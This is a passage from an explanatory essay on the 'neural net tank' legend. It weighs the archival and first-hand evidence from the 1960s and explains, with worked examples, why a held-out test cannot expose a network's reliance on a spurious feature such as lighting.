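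That gap also undermines one of Kaufman's three reasons for thinking somebody invented the story. He found it suspicious that even the earliest sources called it a legend or possibly apocryphal, because he thought it could have happened only five to ten years before 1992. He withdrew that dating in 2017, after a reader pointed him to a 1964 paper by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who had worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs at Philco-Ford. After thirty years, people might well call even a true story a legend if nobody had written it down.

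His second reason is that the story lets listeners feel superior to experts, who ought to have known better. But experts do make such mistakes, as Dietterich did with his insects. Kaufman's remaining reason is that nobody from such a project has ever come forward to say what really happened, although the story is famous. This is strong evidence against Fraser's version, because many people who worked for the Pentagon in the 1980s would still have been active when the story spread online. It is weaker evidence against an event in the 1960s, particularly a secret one. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin did write in 2013 that the story came from him, but he described only a comment he had made at a meeting.

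Branwen's verdict that the story is "definitely not real as usually told" is therefore sound, but it applies only to the usual version. That version involves the Pentagon, 200 photographs and a failed trial, and there is no good reason to believe any of these details. Comparing retellings from the 1990s and later can't establish whether some early network really did learn to measure brightness.

### Incident 29

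The AI Incident Database lists the story as Incident 29, *Image Classification of Battle Tanks*. The description begins by calling the story "potentially apocryphal", but the rest of the entry has the same form as those for real events. It names the United States government as the alleged developer of the system, its deployer and the party it harmed.

The entry dates the incident to 20 September 2011 and marks the date as not an estimate. None of the versions discussed here sets the story in 2011. That is the date of a comment, quoted by Branwen, in which Thom Blake called the story "probably apocryphal". A machine-made classification on the entry's page puts the incident under AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, though the network in the story only sorted photographs.

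Three reports support the entry, but none is a record of the event. The first is Branwen's investigation. The second is a forum page about AI disasters, and the database's excerpt from it is about rationing food, water and electricity on a simulated space flight. The third is the database's own list of entries it had downgraded after changing its definition of an incident. That list, AI Incident Database (2022), named Incident 29 as a candidate for removal because the tank story "may be apocryphal". The entry was still in the database in 2026.

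## Archives and testimony from the 1960s

Papers from the 1960s are a better source than the retellings on whether an early network really mistook light for tanks. The US Army, the Air Force and the intelligence agencies all paid for research on machines that could find targets in photographs, and some of the reports survive. Edward Fredkin and Marvin Minsky, two computer scientists active then, also left accounts of the incident. The documents show that researchers were building machines to recognise tanks by the early 1960s, but not that any of those machines learned to recognise the weather instead.

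### Philco's tank project

The closest known match to the story is a project at Philco-Ford, an electronics company in Pennsylvania, where Laveen Kanal and his colleagues worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs for a US Army agency in the early 1960s. Kanal described the work in the foreword to a 1991 book on neural networks, which *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes at length.

According to Kanal, nobody had yet shown how to train a perceptron with several layers reliably, so the Philco group calculated the weights statistically. This replaced the usual perceptron training, in which the weights are adjusted after each error as the pictures are presented one by one. Each unit in the first layer received input from one region of the image, and the regions overlapped. Like a perceptron, the unit added up its weighted inputs and compared the sum with a threshold. The results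 went to two further levels of weighted units, which made the decision.

Using a statistical method instead of training a network would not have protected the group from the mistake in the story. If the tank pictures had been brighter than the others, the method could have given brightness a large weight for the same reason that a trained network would.

Kanal recalled that the method "worked well enough in practice" for the Army to classify the final reports, although the project had been unclassified until then. Philco could not publish the results. The money it had been promised for the next stage went to a group working on optical filters.

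This is the only known account by someone who worked on the project, and Kanal reports no failure in it. He was writing nearly thirty years later about an approach he thought had lost its funding unfairly, so he had some reason to remember it favorably. But he would have had little reason to mention the project if it had become a standing joke about neural networks.

Branwen also examined the conference paper that Kanal and N. C. Randall published in 1964, before the classified results. It matches the story in some respects, including the number of images. The matching number is weak evidence of a connection, because no dated version of the story from before 1998 gives one. The paper reports neither a failure nor a later trial on fresh photographs. In most versions of the story, the fault is discovered only in such a trial, so the lack of a reported failure is weaker evidence than it seems.

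T. J. Harley, Kanal and Randall described the task in a later Philco paper, from 1968, which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. They called it screening, which meant picking out the parts of a large supply of photographs that a human interpreter should examine. A typical frame covered 1,000 feet by 1,000 feet of ground and, at a resolution of one foot, contained a million picture elements. A target such as an armoured vehicle, with a small border around it, took up 12 feet by 25 feet, or 300 elements, 0.03 per cent of the frame.

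For this job, a machine has to find the target among more than 3,000 patches of the same size, all photographed in the same light, so it can't succeed by judging whether a photograph is bright or dark. Philco might have trained its classifier on patches cut from different photographs, which could have differed in lighting. But a classifier that had learned the lighting would have failed when anyone ran it across a whole frame.

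The 1968 paper also qualifies Kanal's memory of success. It still describes the detection of small targets as the most important and most difficult part of screening, so the classified system had not fully solved the problem, however well it had worked.

### What Philco's filter removed

Branwen concludes that the Philco project could not have suffered from the fault in the story, because its researchers built their dataset correctly. The photographs appear to have been taken in similar light and from a low enough altitude to keep clouds out of them. The researchers also processed the images before classifying them. In a 1962 report on the project, Harley, Kanal and three colleagues recommended a Laplacian filter, which they wrote "eliminates absolute brightness scale".

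A Laplacian filter replaces each pixel with a measure of how much it differs from its neighbours. In the simplest digital version, a computer multiplies the pixel's brightness by four and subtracts the brightness of the pixels above, below, left and right of it. Adding the same amount to every pixel doesn't change the result, because that amount is added four times and subtracted four times.

| Picture | Pixel | Each of its four neighbours | Result of the filter |
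|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| 100 added to every pixel | 160 | 150 | 40 |
| Every pixel doubled | 120 | 100 | 80 |
| Plain area, dark | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Plain area, bright | 150 | 150 | 0 |

The filter also removes gradual changes across a picture, leaving local detail such as edges. If three adjacent pixels have brightness 40, 50 and 60, the middle one equals the average of its neighbours, so the result is zero.

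In Fredkin's and Minsky's accounts, the network measures the total light in a scene. A classifier that received only this filter's output could not do that. But the filter leaves differences in contrast, as the third row of the table shows, and sunlight usually increases contrast. If Philco marked every point where the filter's result exceeded a fixed value, a sunny photograph could have had more marks than an overcast one.

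Shadows are a bigger problem, because strong sun gives them sharp edges, which the filter preserves. In Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's 1992 version, the network learned to tell woods with shadows from woods without them, and a Laplacian filter would not have prevented that. The case that Philco avoided this error therefore depends largely on the similar lighting, which Branwen inferred from a paper and hedges with the word "appear". Branwen is more careful in the detailed discussion than in the summary, saying only that it isn't clear the method could have learned overall brightness.

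### Fredkin's comment

Fredkin wrote in an e-mail to Eliezer Yudkowsky on 26 February 2013 that the story came from him. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* reproduces the e-mail from Yudkowsky's quotation. Fredkin recalled attending a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, where somebody gave a paper on how "a random net could be trained to detect the tanks in the picture". At the end he stood up and said that the picture with the tanks had obviously been made on a sunny day, and the picture of the same field without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the net had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

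This is first-hand evidence that Fredkin made the suggestion, but not that he was right. He did not say how the speaker replied or whether anyone checked. Branwen points out that Fredkin was well connected in a small field, so he would probably have heard, and mentioned it, if someone had shown he was right.

Fredkin was also remembering something from fifty years before, after the story had become famous, and later versions may have coloured his memory. He put the tanks in sunshine, not under cloud as Yudkowsky did, which suggests that he was not simply repeating what he had read in Yudkowsky. The earliest printed versions also have the tanks in sunshine, so he could have picked up the detail from Dreyfus, but the match would also be expected if those versions descended from his comment.

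His suggestion made technical sense for the networks of the time. One of the research papers attached to the CIA memo *Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated Image Recognition* (1963) explains the perceptron through a pencil-and-paper model. Each of the model's ten units is connected to a scattered set of light sensors and switches on if at least four of them are lit. Each unit that is on adds a positive or negative weight to a total, and the trainer adjusts the weights until the total is positive for the letter P and negative for the letter E.

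If such a network received a photograph instead of a letter, a brighter picture would light more sensors and switch on more units, so overall brightness would affect much of the network. A tank that filled a small part of the scene would affect only the few units connected to that part. A random net that worked directly on the light from two photographs could well have behaved as Fredkin suggested, but one that received only the output of a Laplacian could not.

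### Minsky's two perceptrons

Minsky told the tank story on film in 2011, straight after a different story about a perceptron. In the perceptron story, a friend in Italy had trained a machine to distinguish the scores of Bach's chorales from those of chorales by conservatory students. Minsky noticed that one set had single whole notes in one bottom corner of the page, where the other usually had four quarter notes. He told his friend that the machine could separate the two sets from that corner alone, and the friend checked the data and confirmed that it had done so.

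Minsky then said that "a similar thing" had happened at an American research institution. A perceptron built for military purposes perfectly distinguished forest scenes with camouflaged tanks from those without. A few hours later the researchers were embarrassed to find that the two rolls of film had been developed differently. One set of pictures was slightly darker, and the perceptron was measuring the total light.

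The Bach story is much better evidence than the tank story. Minsky claimed to have spotted the fault himself, he knew the researcher, and somebody checked his guess against the data. However, he hesitated over whether it was the left or the right corner, and a film made decades later is weaker evidence than a laboratory record. Still, if his memory is roughly right, an early perceptron learned an accidental feature of its training data, the layout of the sheet music.

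Branwen notes that Minsky named no institution, researcher, date or branch of the military when he told the tank story. Minsky did not say that he had seen the photographs or spoken to anybody who had. He may have heard the story from Fredkin, or from someone who had heard it from him, so the two men's accounts can't be counted as independent. Fredkin blamed the weather, while Minsky blamed the way the film was developed.

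Another listener, Tom White, recalled in 2017 that Minsky had been telling some version of the story in classes at MIT about twenty years earlier, and that the results were supposedly classified. Kanal's results were classified, so this detail may come from the Philco project, but secrecy is also an obvious thing to add to a story about military research that nobody can document.

### From a question to a legend

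Branwen combines Fredkin's and Kanal's testimony into a single seven-step account of how the legend began. The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

| Step | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Kanal and Randall's tank work is the subject of a talk, some time between 1960 and 1963, and Fredkin is in the audience | None. Fredkin named neither the speaker nor the company |
| Fredkin asks whether the network has learned brightness | His e-mail of 2013 |
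| Nobody present can answer him | None. The e-mail ends with his suggestion |
| People repeat the story and turn the possible flaw into an actual one | None |
| Philco publishes nothing that would correct the rumour | Kanal confirmed that the Army classified the results, but mentioned no rumour |
| Tellers invent the missing details, such as how the researchers found the mistake | The published versions do contradict one another and gain details over time |
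| Dreyfus publishes a version, which spreads around the world | He did publish it, though many later versions differ from his |

The fourth step is a guess, but a plausible one. It was a good criticism to say that the network might only be measuring the light, and only a small change would turn that into a good story in which the network was found to be doing so.

The first step is the doubtful one, because Fredkin's description doesn't fit Philco very well. He remembered a trained random net, but Kanal said that Philco's weights came from statistical estimates, not training, and nothing in Kanal's account suggests random connections. Fredkin also described a picture of a field with tanks and another of the same field without them, which sounds more like a two-slide demonstration than a collection of aerial photographs.

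The place doesn't fit either. A long bibliography from Kanal's 1972 survey, which Agrawala reprinted, lists a paper that Kanal and three colleagues gave at a conference in Chicago in 1962 and the 1964 paper with Randall, but no talk by Kanal in Los Angeles. Bibliographies leave out many talks, so he or a colleague may have given one there, but no record of it has turned up. Branwen notes that Fredkin's company was in Los Angeles and did imaging work for military customers, so Fredkin could plausibly have attended such a meeting, whoever was speaking.

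Fredkin's description of the network fits the perceptron group at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo rather better, because its machines did use random connections. In March 1961, one of the group's researchers, Albert Murray, gave a talk on using perceptrons to interpret photographs, according to *Undercover Algorithm* (O'Connor, 2023). But Murray spoke in Washington, so he isn't an obvious match for the man in Los Angeles.

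Branwen also wonders whether Fredkin's question prompted Philco to reduce its images to black and white, which would have shown that brightness was not responsible. The dates make this unlikely, since Fredkin would have had to hear about the project and ask his question before the group's 1962 report, which already discussed correcting for brightness.

### Perceptrons for the photo-interpreters

Branwen argues that if the story came from another US Army neural-network project, that project would have left further reports, which the government would have declassified by now. Branwen adds that tanks do not seem to have been a major focus of early research. Jürgen Schmidhuber's history of neural networks doesn't mention them, and most of Branwen's searches for papers about tanks found papers about chemical storage tanks instead.

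The government has declassified some reports from such projects. O'Connor, a former imagery analyst, used them to reconstruct the history of a secret programme at the National Photographic Interpretation Center, which examined pictures from American spy planes and satellites. By 1960 the centre's director, Arthur Lundahl, could see that his staff would never keep up with the satellite film, even with enormous amounts of overtime. He set aside money for research on machines that could distinguish man-made objects from natural ones and find particular shapes.

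In March 1963 Lundahl asked his head of research, John Cain, whether they wanted to support the perceptron. Cain's staff attended briefings on two learning machines that month. One was Cornell's perceptron, which the Navy could no longer afford to fund. The other was Conflex I, a "conditioned reflex computer" that had grown out of an Air Force contract. The CIA memo describes the perceptron research as thorough but slow, and recommends supporting it. The centre went on studying perceptrons until 1966.

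A January 1966 document quoted by O'Connor justifies the centre's next contract by listing what other agencies had built. The Army had a Tactical Target Recognizer, a Natural Image Computer and a Stanford machine called Minos II. The Air Force had an Automatic Target Recognition Device. According to the document, all of them had "serious deficiencies" for what interpreters would need.

The document doesn't connect that phrase with weather, brightness or any particular test, so it isn't clear evidence of the tank story. The best-known obstacle was the need for images of a standard size and orientation, which Cain had written in 1963 limited all these systems. A machine that had learned to recognise an aircraft pointing north might not recognise one pointing east.

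O'Connor's discovery also weakens the argument from silence. Some of the files had been open since 2005, yet O'Connor knew of no earlier publication about the intelligence agencies' study of the perceptron. If historians could overlook a four-year programme for that long, they could also have overlooked a single embarrassing incident at an Army contractor.

The papers that Cornell supplied to the centre describe how its system would have worked. A scanner would divide an aerial photograph into points, each with one of sixteen levels of brightness. A computer would then compare each point with a square frame of points around it. It would mark the point as part of an object only if the point's brightness differed from the frame's average by at least one level and by at least twice the standard deviation, a measure of how much brightness varied within the frame. Extra light that brightened every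 point equally would raise the point and the average by the same amount and leave the standard deviation unchanged, so the procedure, like Philco's filter, ignored overall brightness.

The computer next separated the marked objects, turned them all the same way and enlarged them to a standard size. The perceptron only classified the resulting black silhouettes. In a test with artificial silhouettes, it correctly classified 444 out of 450 objects, including 59 out of 60 "tanks". These images contained no weather for it to learn. The "tanks" may not have been military, because one of the Cornell papers gives storage tanks as an example of the objects to be recognised. Harley, Kanal and Randall remarked that oil tanks were a favourite of experimenters because they look the same from every direction.

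### Tanks against background in 1966

The declassified document closest to the story is *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), a contractor's final report from which censors removed the contractor's name. The project used a scanner with narrow slits at different angles. Its signal was meant to stay essentially the same however a target was turned or shifted in the picture. A learning program then sorted the signals into two classes. The researchers had planned to use the Conflex I machine, but its disc memory failed, so they simulated it on other computers.

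In one experiment, the program had to distinguish pictures of tanks from a background class of natural terrain and other man-made objects. The report lists tanks separately from "tactical vehicles" such as trucks, which suggests that they were military tanks. When tested on pictures not used in training, the program correctly classified 88.9 per cent of the tanks and 61.4 per cent of the backgrounds. The report gives the overall result as 84.3 per cent.

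The 84.3 per cent figure is an average of the program's scores on pictures with and without tanks, weighted by the number of each. It is possible only if about five-sixths of the test pictures showed tanks, so a program that always answered "tank" would have done almost as well, scoring about 83 per cent. With equal numbers of each kind of picture, the actual program would have scored about 75 per cent, which is better than guessing but well below the perfect score in the story.

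In most of the project's other experiments, which the researchers called "memorization", they tested the program on its own training pictures after turning or shifting them, because tests on new pictures were much more complex to run. Even so, the second of the project's two signal-processing methods detected only 362 out of 471 targets and raised false alarms on 150 out of 408 backgrounds. These totals cover several kinds of target and combine memorization tests with tests on new pictures.

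The researchers suspected that "over-training" might have spoiled the program's representation of each class. They had kept adjusting the weights until it made no errors on the training pictures, including some very poor examples. This is close to overfitting, which shows up as errors on new pictures. The fault in the story is different, because the network there passes the test on new pictures, in which the weather happens to coincide with the presence or absence of tanks just as it did in training.

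The report doesn't mention weather or film developing as an explanation for any result. Its main test was whether rotating a photograph changed the output. A program that measured only brightness would have passed perfectly, because rotation doesn't change how much light a photograph lets through.

The equipment in the tank experiment makes that mistake unlikely, though. It compared the scanner's signal with a set of standard waveforms, using an adapted version of correlation, a statistical measure. Ordinary correlation depends only on a signal's shape, so adding a constant to the signal or doubling it makes no difference. If the adapted version kept this property, a generally brighter photograph would have given the same result.

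The researchers also knew that differences in the total amount of light could reveal the answer. When they tested the scanner on triangles, squares and other simple shapes, they made all the shapes equal in area so that each let through the same amount of light. They did not report a similar control for the tank photographs, which would have been much harder to match.

In an appendix they complained that each company in the field seemed to choose photographs that suited the peculiarities of its own machine, "since good results promote any program". They wanted the companies and agencies to share a library of targets photographed in different seasons and surroundings and on film of varying quality. The army in the story needed a collection like that. By 1966, then, at least one group of target-recognition researchers understood much of the story's lesson about data and could explain it without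 the anecdote.

### How much tank research there was

These files show that Branwen underestimated how much military research was done on learning machines, but they only partly contradict the claim that tanks were not a major focus. At the photographic centre, tanks were one target among many. *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* expresses regret that most of its pictures showed civilian subjects, and its classes included bridges, runways and orchards. Armoured vehicles mattered more in the Army's projects. They come first in the list of tactical targets in Philco's 1968 paper, and they would have been an obvious target for a machine called the Tactical Target Recognizer.

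The story may therefore have started somewhere other than Philco, even though Philco's is the project whose researchers published their work. Another contractor could have shown Fredkin his two pictures, and a perceptron somewhere could have learned to measure the light in them. No record of either has turned up in the declassified papers or in O'Connor's history. The documents most likely to settle the question are the final reports that the Army classified after Philco's tank project and the test results for the Army's other recognisers.

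## Why a test on held-back photographs cannot expose the mistake

No surviving document shows an early network mistaking light for tanks, but the numbers in the story are enough to show that the researchers' test would have missed such a mistake, and so would a larger test of the same kind.

### Two rules with the same score

In the army's collection, the sky is cloudy in every photograph with a tank and sunny in every photograph without one. A rule that detects tanks and a rule that detects cloudy skies therefore give the same answers on the held-back photographs, and both score 100 out of 100. If the researchers had collected a million photographs in the same way, the two rules would still have had identical scores.

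A perfect score on the held-back photographs puts a probable limit on the network's error rate. Suppose the network is wrong about a fraction *e* of all the photographs that the army might take under the same arrangements. Its chance of getting 100 randomly chosen ones right is (1 − *e*)<sup>100</sup>, which falls to 5 per cent when *e* is 2.95 per cent. A perfect score on 100 photographs therefore gives 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 3 per cent. This limit applies only to photographs collected in the same way. The weather rule gets all of those right, but it is right only half the time on the Pentagon's photographs, where *T* and *W* are independent.

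A few exceptions in the collection would not have helped much. If 2 per cent of the photographs had shown tanks in sunshine or empty forest under cloud, the weather rule would still have scored about 98 per cent, which would have satisfied most researchers. They would have had to score the exceptions separately to notice the problem.

Geirhos and colleagues use the same reasoning to classify decision rules. Their widest category contains every possible rule, including useless ones. A Narrower category within it contains the rules that get the training examples right, and a still narrower one contains the rules that also pass a held-out test. The narrowest category contains the intended rule, which still works when conditions change. The table applies this to the story, again assuming that half of the Pentagon's photographs show tanks and that the weather is unrelated to whether a photograph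 shows one.

| Rule | Score on 100 training photographs | Score on 100 held-out photographs | Score on 100 Pentagon photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "tank" | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Memorise the training photographs and guess at the rest | 100 | about 50 | about 50 |
| Answer from the weather | 100 | 100 | about 50 |
| Answer from the presence of a tank | 100 | 100 | 100 |

To demonstrate the problem, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer indicated shape. It had learned to use position, although it could also have used shape or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.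 A convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights all over a picture, could not have learned this shortcut.

A rule that counted white pixels would still have told the stars from the moons after their positions changed, and would have failed only when their sizes changed. Passing one test under new conditions therefore does not prove that a system has learned the intended criterion.

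### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different systems that do equally well on a held-out test. One of their examples is a simple epidemic model with two unknowns, the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease and the average number of days *D* they stay infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, so the early data determine only that difference. For instance, β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and β = 0.7 with *D* = 2 fit growth of 0.2 a day equally well. The first pair implies that about 30 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 4.5 per cent.

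D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where a shortcut improves accuracy on the training data. Doctors, for example, sometimes draw on the skin around a growth that they think is cancerous. They may know things about the patient that a photograph does not show, so the most accurate program for those photographs would have to use the ink. In the tank story, by contrast, a rule based on tanks and a rule based on the weather would both have scored 100 out of 100, so the data gave no grounds for choosing between them.

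D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image network on the same photographs, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, averaging 75.9 per cent correct with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones.

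This is good evidence that models with equal test scores can have learned different criteria. But comparing copies exposes a shortcut only if the copies learn different rules. Fifty tank networks might all have learned to measure the light, and their agreement would have made them look reliable. Whether they would have agreed depends on how strongly training favours the light over the tank.

### A worked example

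Suppose each photograph has 10,000 pixels and the brightness of each pixel varies randomly and independently, with a standard deviation of 1. Sunshine adds 0.1 to every pixel. A tank adds 1 to each of 100 pixels, in a different place in each photograph. Someone judging the weather from a single pixel would be right only 52 per cent of the time.

One of the simplest things a network can do is add up all the pixels. The random variations largely cancel out, so the total has a standard deviation of only √10,000, or 100. Sunshine adds 10,000 × 0.1, or 1,000, to the total. Sunny and cloudy photographs are therefore 10 standard deviations apart, and a threshold halfway between them misclassifies about one photograph in 3.5 million. A tank adds 100 × 1, or 100, which is one standard deviation. Even if the weather never changed, the best threshold on the total would classify only about 69 per cent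 of photographs correctly as having a tank or not.

Suppose the army photographs its tanks under cloud and the empty forest in sunshine, as in Yudkowsky's version. The next table gives the average total for each kind of photograph, compared with an empty forest under cloud. The best threshold for the army's collection is 550, halfway between the averages for its two kinds of photograph, and the network labels a photograph "tank" if its total is below that.

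| Kind of photograph | In the army's collection | Average total | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, cloudy | yes | 100 | tank |
| Empty forest, sunny | yes | 1,000 | no tank |
| Empty forest, cloudy | no | 0 | tank (wrong) |
| Tank, sunny | no | 1,100 | no tank (wrong) |

All four averages are at least 4.5 standard deviations from the threshold, so the network would almost certainly classify all 100 held-out photographs correctly, but only about half of the Pentagon's. The tanks in this example make its task slightly harder, because they brighten the pictures that it identifies by their darkness.

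The training procedure also pushes the network towards the total. At the start, training a simple network with one weight per pixel changes each weight roughly in proportion to the average difference between the two groups of photographs at that pixel. Sunshine contributes 0.1 to that difference at every pixel. Tanks contribute only 0.01, because a tank covers any given pixel in about one tank photograph in a hundred.

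The 69 per cent limit applies only to rules that use the total for the whole picture, and other rules do far better. If the tank is a block of ten pixels by ten, a program could add up every block of that size separately. The total for a block has a standard deviation of 10, so a tank raises it by 10 standard deviations and sunshine by only one. A program that answered "tank" whenever any block was more than 6.5 standard deviations above its cloudy average would make less than one mistake in a thousand photographs, whatever the weather. A program can therefore detect the tanks easily, but only if it checks thousands of blocks.

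Real pixels are also not independent. If the camera's exposure varied so that all the pixels in a photograph rose or fell together, with a standard deviation of 0.1, this variation would not cancel out, and the total would identify the weather only about 69 per cent of the time. A filter like Philco's would also remove the sunshine in this example completely, because the sunshine adds the same amount to every pixel.

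### The preference for simple features

Networks may rely on a simple rule even when they could in principle learn a more complicated one. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate two classes. In one of their datasets, a single cut-off on one number separates the classes. A second number separates them equally well but needs two cut-offs, because one class lies between two groups of the other. Shah and colleagues proved that a network with one layer of units between input and output, trained by the usual method, learns to rely almost entirely on the simple number. Its weights for the other number hardly move from their random starting values.

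Shah and colleagues also tested larger networks on pictures that put a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a 1 above a photograph of a truck. The networks used only the digit, and shuffling the vehicles had no effect on their answers. Yet one of the networks reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone. In another dataset, the simple feature predicted the correct label only 95 per cent of the time and the complex features always did, but the networks still used the simple one. The researchers built these datasets to separate simple features from complex ones, and they conjecture that their results apply more widely.

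The total amount of light is about as simple as a feature of a photograph can be. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes a similar case in which networks trained on images where texture matters learned from a few patterns of brightness that change slowly across the picture, although many finer patterns predicted the labels better.

The size of a feature can also affect how much a network relies on it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated how well a feature predicts the label from its "availability", meaning how easily a network can extract it. They trained a network on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the right answer, and it favoured the larger shape even when the smaller one was the better guide. The tank story is quite similar, because the weather covers the whole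 photograph and a tank covers a small part of it. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), which uses its own measure of availability, found that availability rises as the shortcut matches the labels more closely.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) traces the preference to the usual measure of error in classification. For example, a system might receive only two numbers: a weather reading of +10 or −10, and a tank reading of +1 or −1 that always has the same sign. The system multiplies each reading by a weight and adds the products. With long enough training, it approaches the smallest weights that keep every example a fixed distance, called the margin, from the threshold. A unit of weight on the weather reading changes the sum ten times as much as a unit on the tank reading, so the weather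 gets ten times the weight. Because its reading is also ten times as large, the weather contributes 100 times as much to the sum as the tank.

Puli and colleagues proved that the preference for a shortcut can persist even when the shortcut is sometimes wrong. In their main demonstration, the shortcut was right for about 90 per cent of 1,000 training examples and the intended feature was always right. Each example also contained 298 inputs of pure noise. The system got every training example right by using the shortcut for most of them and effectively memorising the exceptions from their noise. On new examples where the shortcut was right only 10 per cent of the time, its accuracy fell below 40 per cent.

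Their remedy is a measure of error that penalises margins that are too large as well as too small, so training pushes them all towards the same value. This discourages shortcuts, because a system that relies on one has smaller margins on the exceptions. The remedy worked on several standard datasets, but it would not have helped the army. There were no exceptions among the photographs, so a system that relied on the weather alone would have given them all the same margin.

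### How inevitable the preference is

Hermann and colleagues concluded that a simple type of nonlinear network is inevitably biased towards available features, and they found linear systems relatively free of this bias. Puli and colleagues' system relied on the shortcut even though it was linear. The two studies used different data, however. Hermann and colleagues' examples had no extra noise inputs that a system could use to memorise exceptions.

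In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) proved that linear systems that minimise squared error make almost no use of a spurious feature if they have plenty of data and no penalty on large weights. This is compatible with Puli and colleagues' theorem, since squared error penalises overshooting the target and so works rather like their remedy.

Engineers often add a penalty on large weights, because a moderate one can reduce the error on held-out data. In their other main result, Bombari and Mondelli proved that the penalty with the lowest held-out error lies in a range where a larger penalty means more reliance on the spurious feature. So an engineer who uses a held-out test to choose the settings may end up with a system that relies more on the shortcut.

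Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, attribute the preference largely to the ReLU, a standard component that outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. The more common view is that the training procedure causes it. When they replaced ReLUs with functions designed by computer for a particular task, they could steer networks towards different features of the same images. This supports Yudkowsky's suggestion to Hibbard that a slightly different algorithm might have learned to recognise tanks from the same photographs that led another to recognise the weather.

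But their method would not have solved the army's problem by itself. It chooses the replacement function by how well the resulting networks do on further examples, and if tanks and clouds always coincide in those examples, the results can't show which function is better. Teney and colleagues also found the usual preference close to ideal for ordinary image classification, so removing it might avoid some shortcuts but produce a worse classifier.

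In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tried to make networks learn more of what their data contain. After several rounds of a modified training procedure, the middle layers of image networks held considerably more information about the features that networks from early rounds had neglected. Several related methods did no better than ordinary training when Yunis applied them to groups of language models. Even where such methods work, someone still has to decide which learned feature they want.

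### What exceptions and extra data can do

Recent theory suggests that what a network learns depends heavily on whether its training data contain any exceptions to a shortcut. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a network meant to learn a rule based on whether two inputs have the same sign, so neither input is useful alone. A third input is a shortcut that usually gives the right answer, and the exceptions are the examples where it gives the wrong one. They proved that the network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. If exceptions become rare enough as the number of inputs grows, the network's accuracy tends towards 100 per cent on ordinary examples and towards zero on the exceptions. This happens even with enough data to learn the intended rule if there were no shortcut.

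LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that, if the share of exceptions stays constant, the network eventually learns the intended rule as well, without forgetting the shortcut. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) offers an explanation. Under the usual measure of error, an example with margin *m* pushes on the weights in proportion to 1/(1 + e<sup>*m*</sup>), so examples that the network already gets right by a wide margin have little effect. Suppose a shortcut gives 98 examples a margin of 5 and two exceptions a margin of −5. The 98 examples push with a combined strength of about 0.66 and the two exceptions with about 1.99, three times as much. In a capable enough network, the push from the exceptions can overcome the preference for the shortcut. The army's collection had no exceptions, so nothing would have pushed its network away from relying on the weather.

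A shortcut can still prevail when some examples contradict it. For a simple linear model, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for this: the shortcut's strength multiplied by 2α − 1 must exceed that of the intended feature, where α is the share of examples that the shortcut gets right. By this formula, a shortcut ten times as strong as the intended feature would prevail if it were right for more than 55 per cent of examples.

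Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, considered the effect of more data. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the labels in as few bits as possible. The total includes the bits needed to describe the rule and, for each example, a number of bits that grows the worse the rule predicts the label. Suppose a tank rule takes 5,000 more bits to describe than a weather rule but saves 0.05 bits per photograph. The tank rule gives the shorter total description after 5,000/0.05, or 100,000, photographs. If the weather predicts the labels perfectly, the tank rule saves nothing per photograph, and its total stays longer however much data is added. In their experiments with coloured handwritten digits, networks changed from one feature to another much as the theory predicted. More data can also do harm, because a complicated but unreliable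 cue may then save enough bits to be learned.

### How likely a perfect match is

A network can therefore learn the weather, ordinary training may well favour doing so, and the researchers' test could not have detected the mistake. The theorems do not establish how often this happens, because they assume a dataset that already contains a shortcut.

Photographs taken on the same day usually share their weather, so the chance that weather matches the labels depends more on the number of days than on the number of photographs. If the army photographed tanks on one day and empty forest on another, and each day was equally likely to be sunny or cloudy, the weather would match the labels perfectly half the time. With five independently chosen days for each subject, the probability would be 2 × (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, or one in 512.

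But the weather is only one of many properties that might match the labels. Suppose there were 20, such as the roll of film or the time of day, and each varied independently from day to day between two equally likely values. With only two days of photography, at least one would almost certainly match the labels. With ten days the probability would be about 4 per cent, although a network could still learn a property that matched on nine days out of ten. The Dreyfuses' argument that a new set of photographs would contain some other coincidence is therefore strong for hasty collections but much weaker for careful ones. The figure of 20 is invented, and no theorem can give the right number for a real collection.

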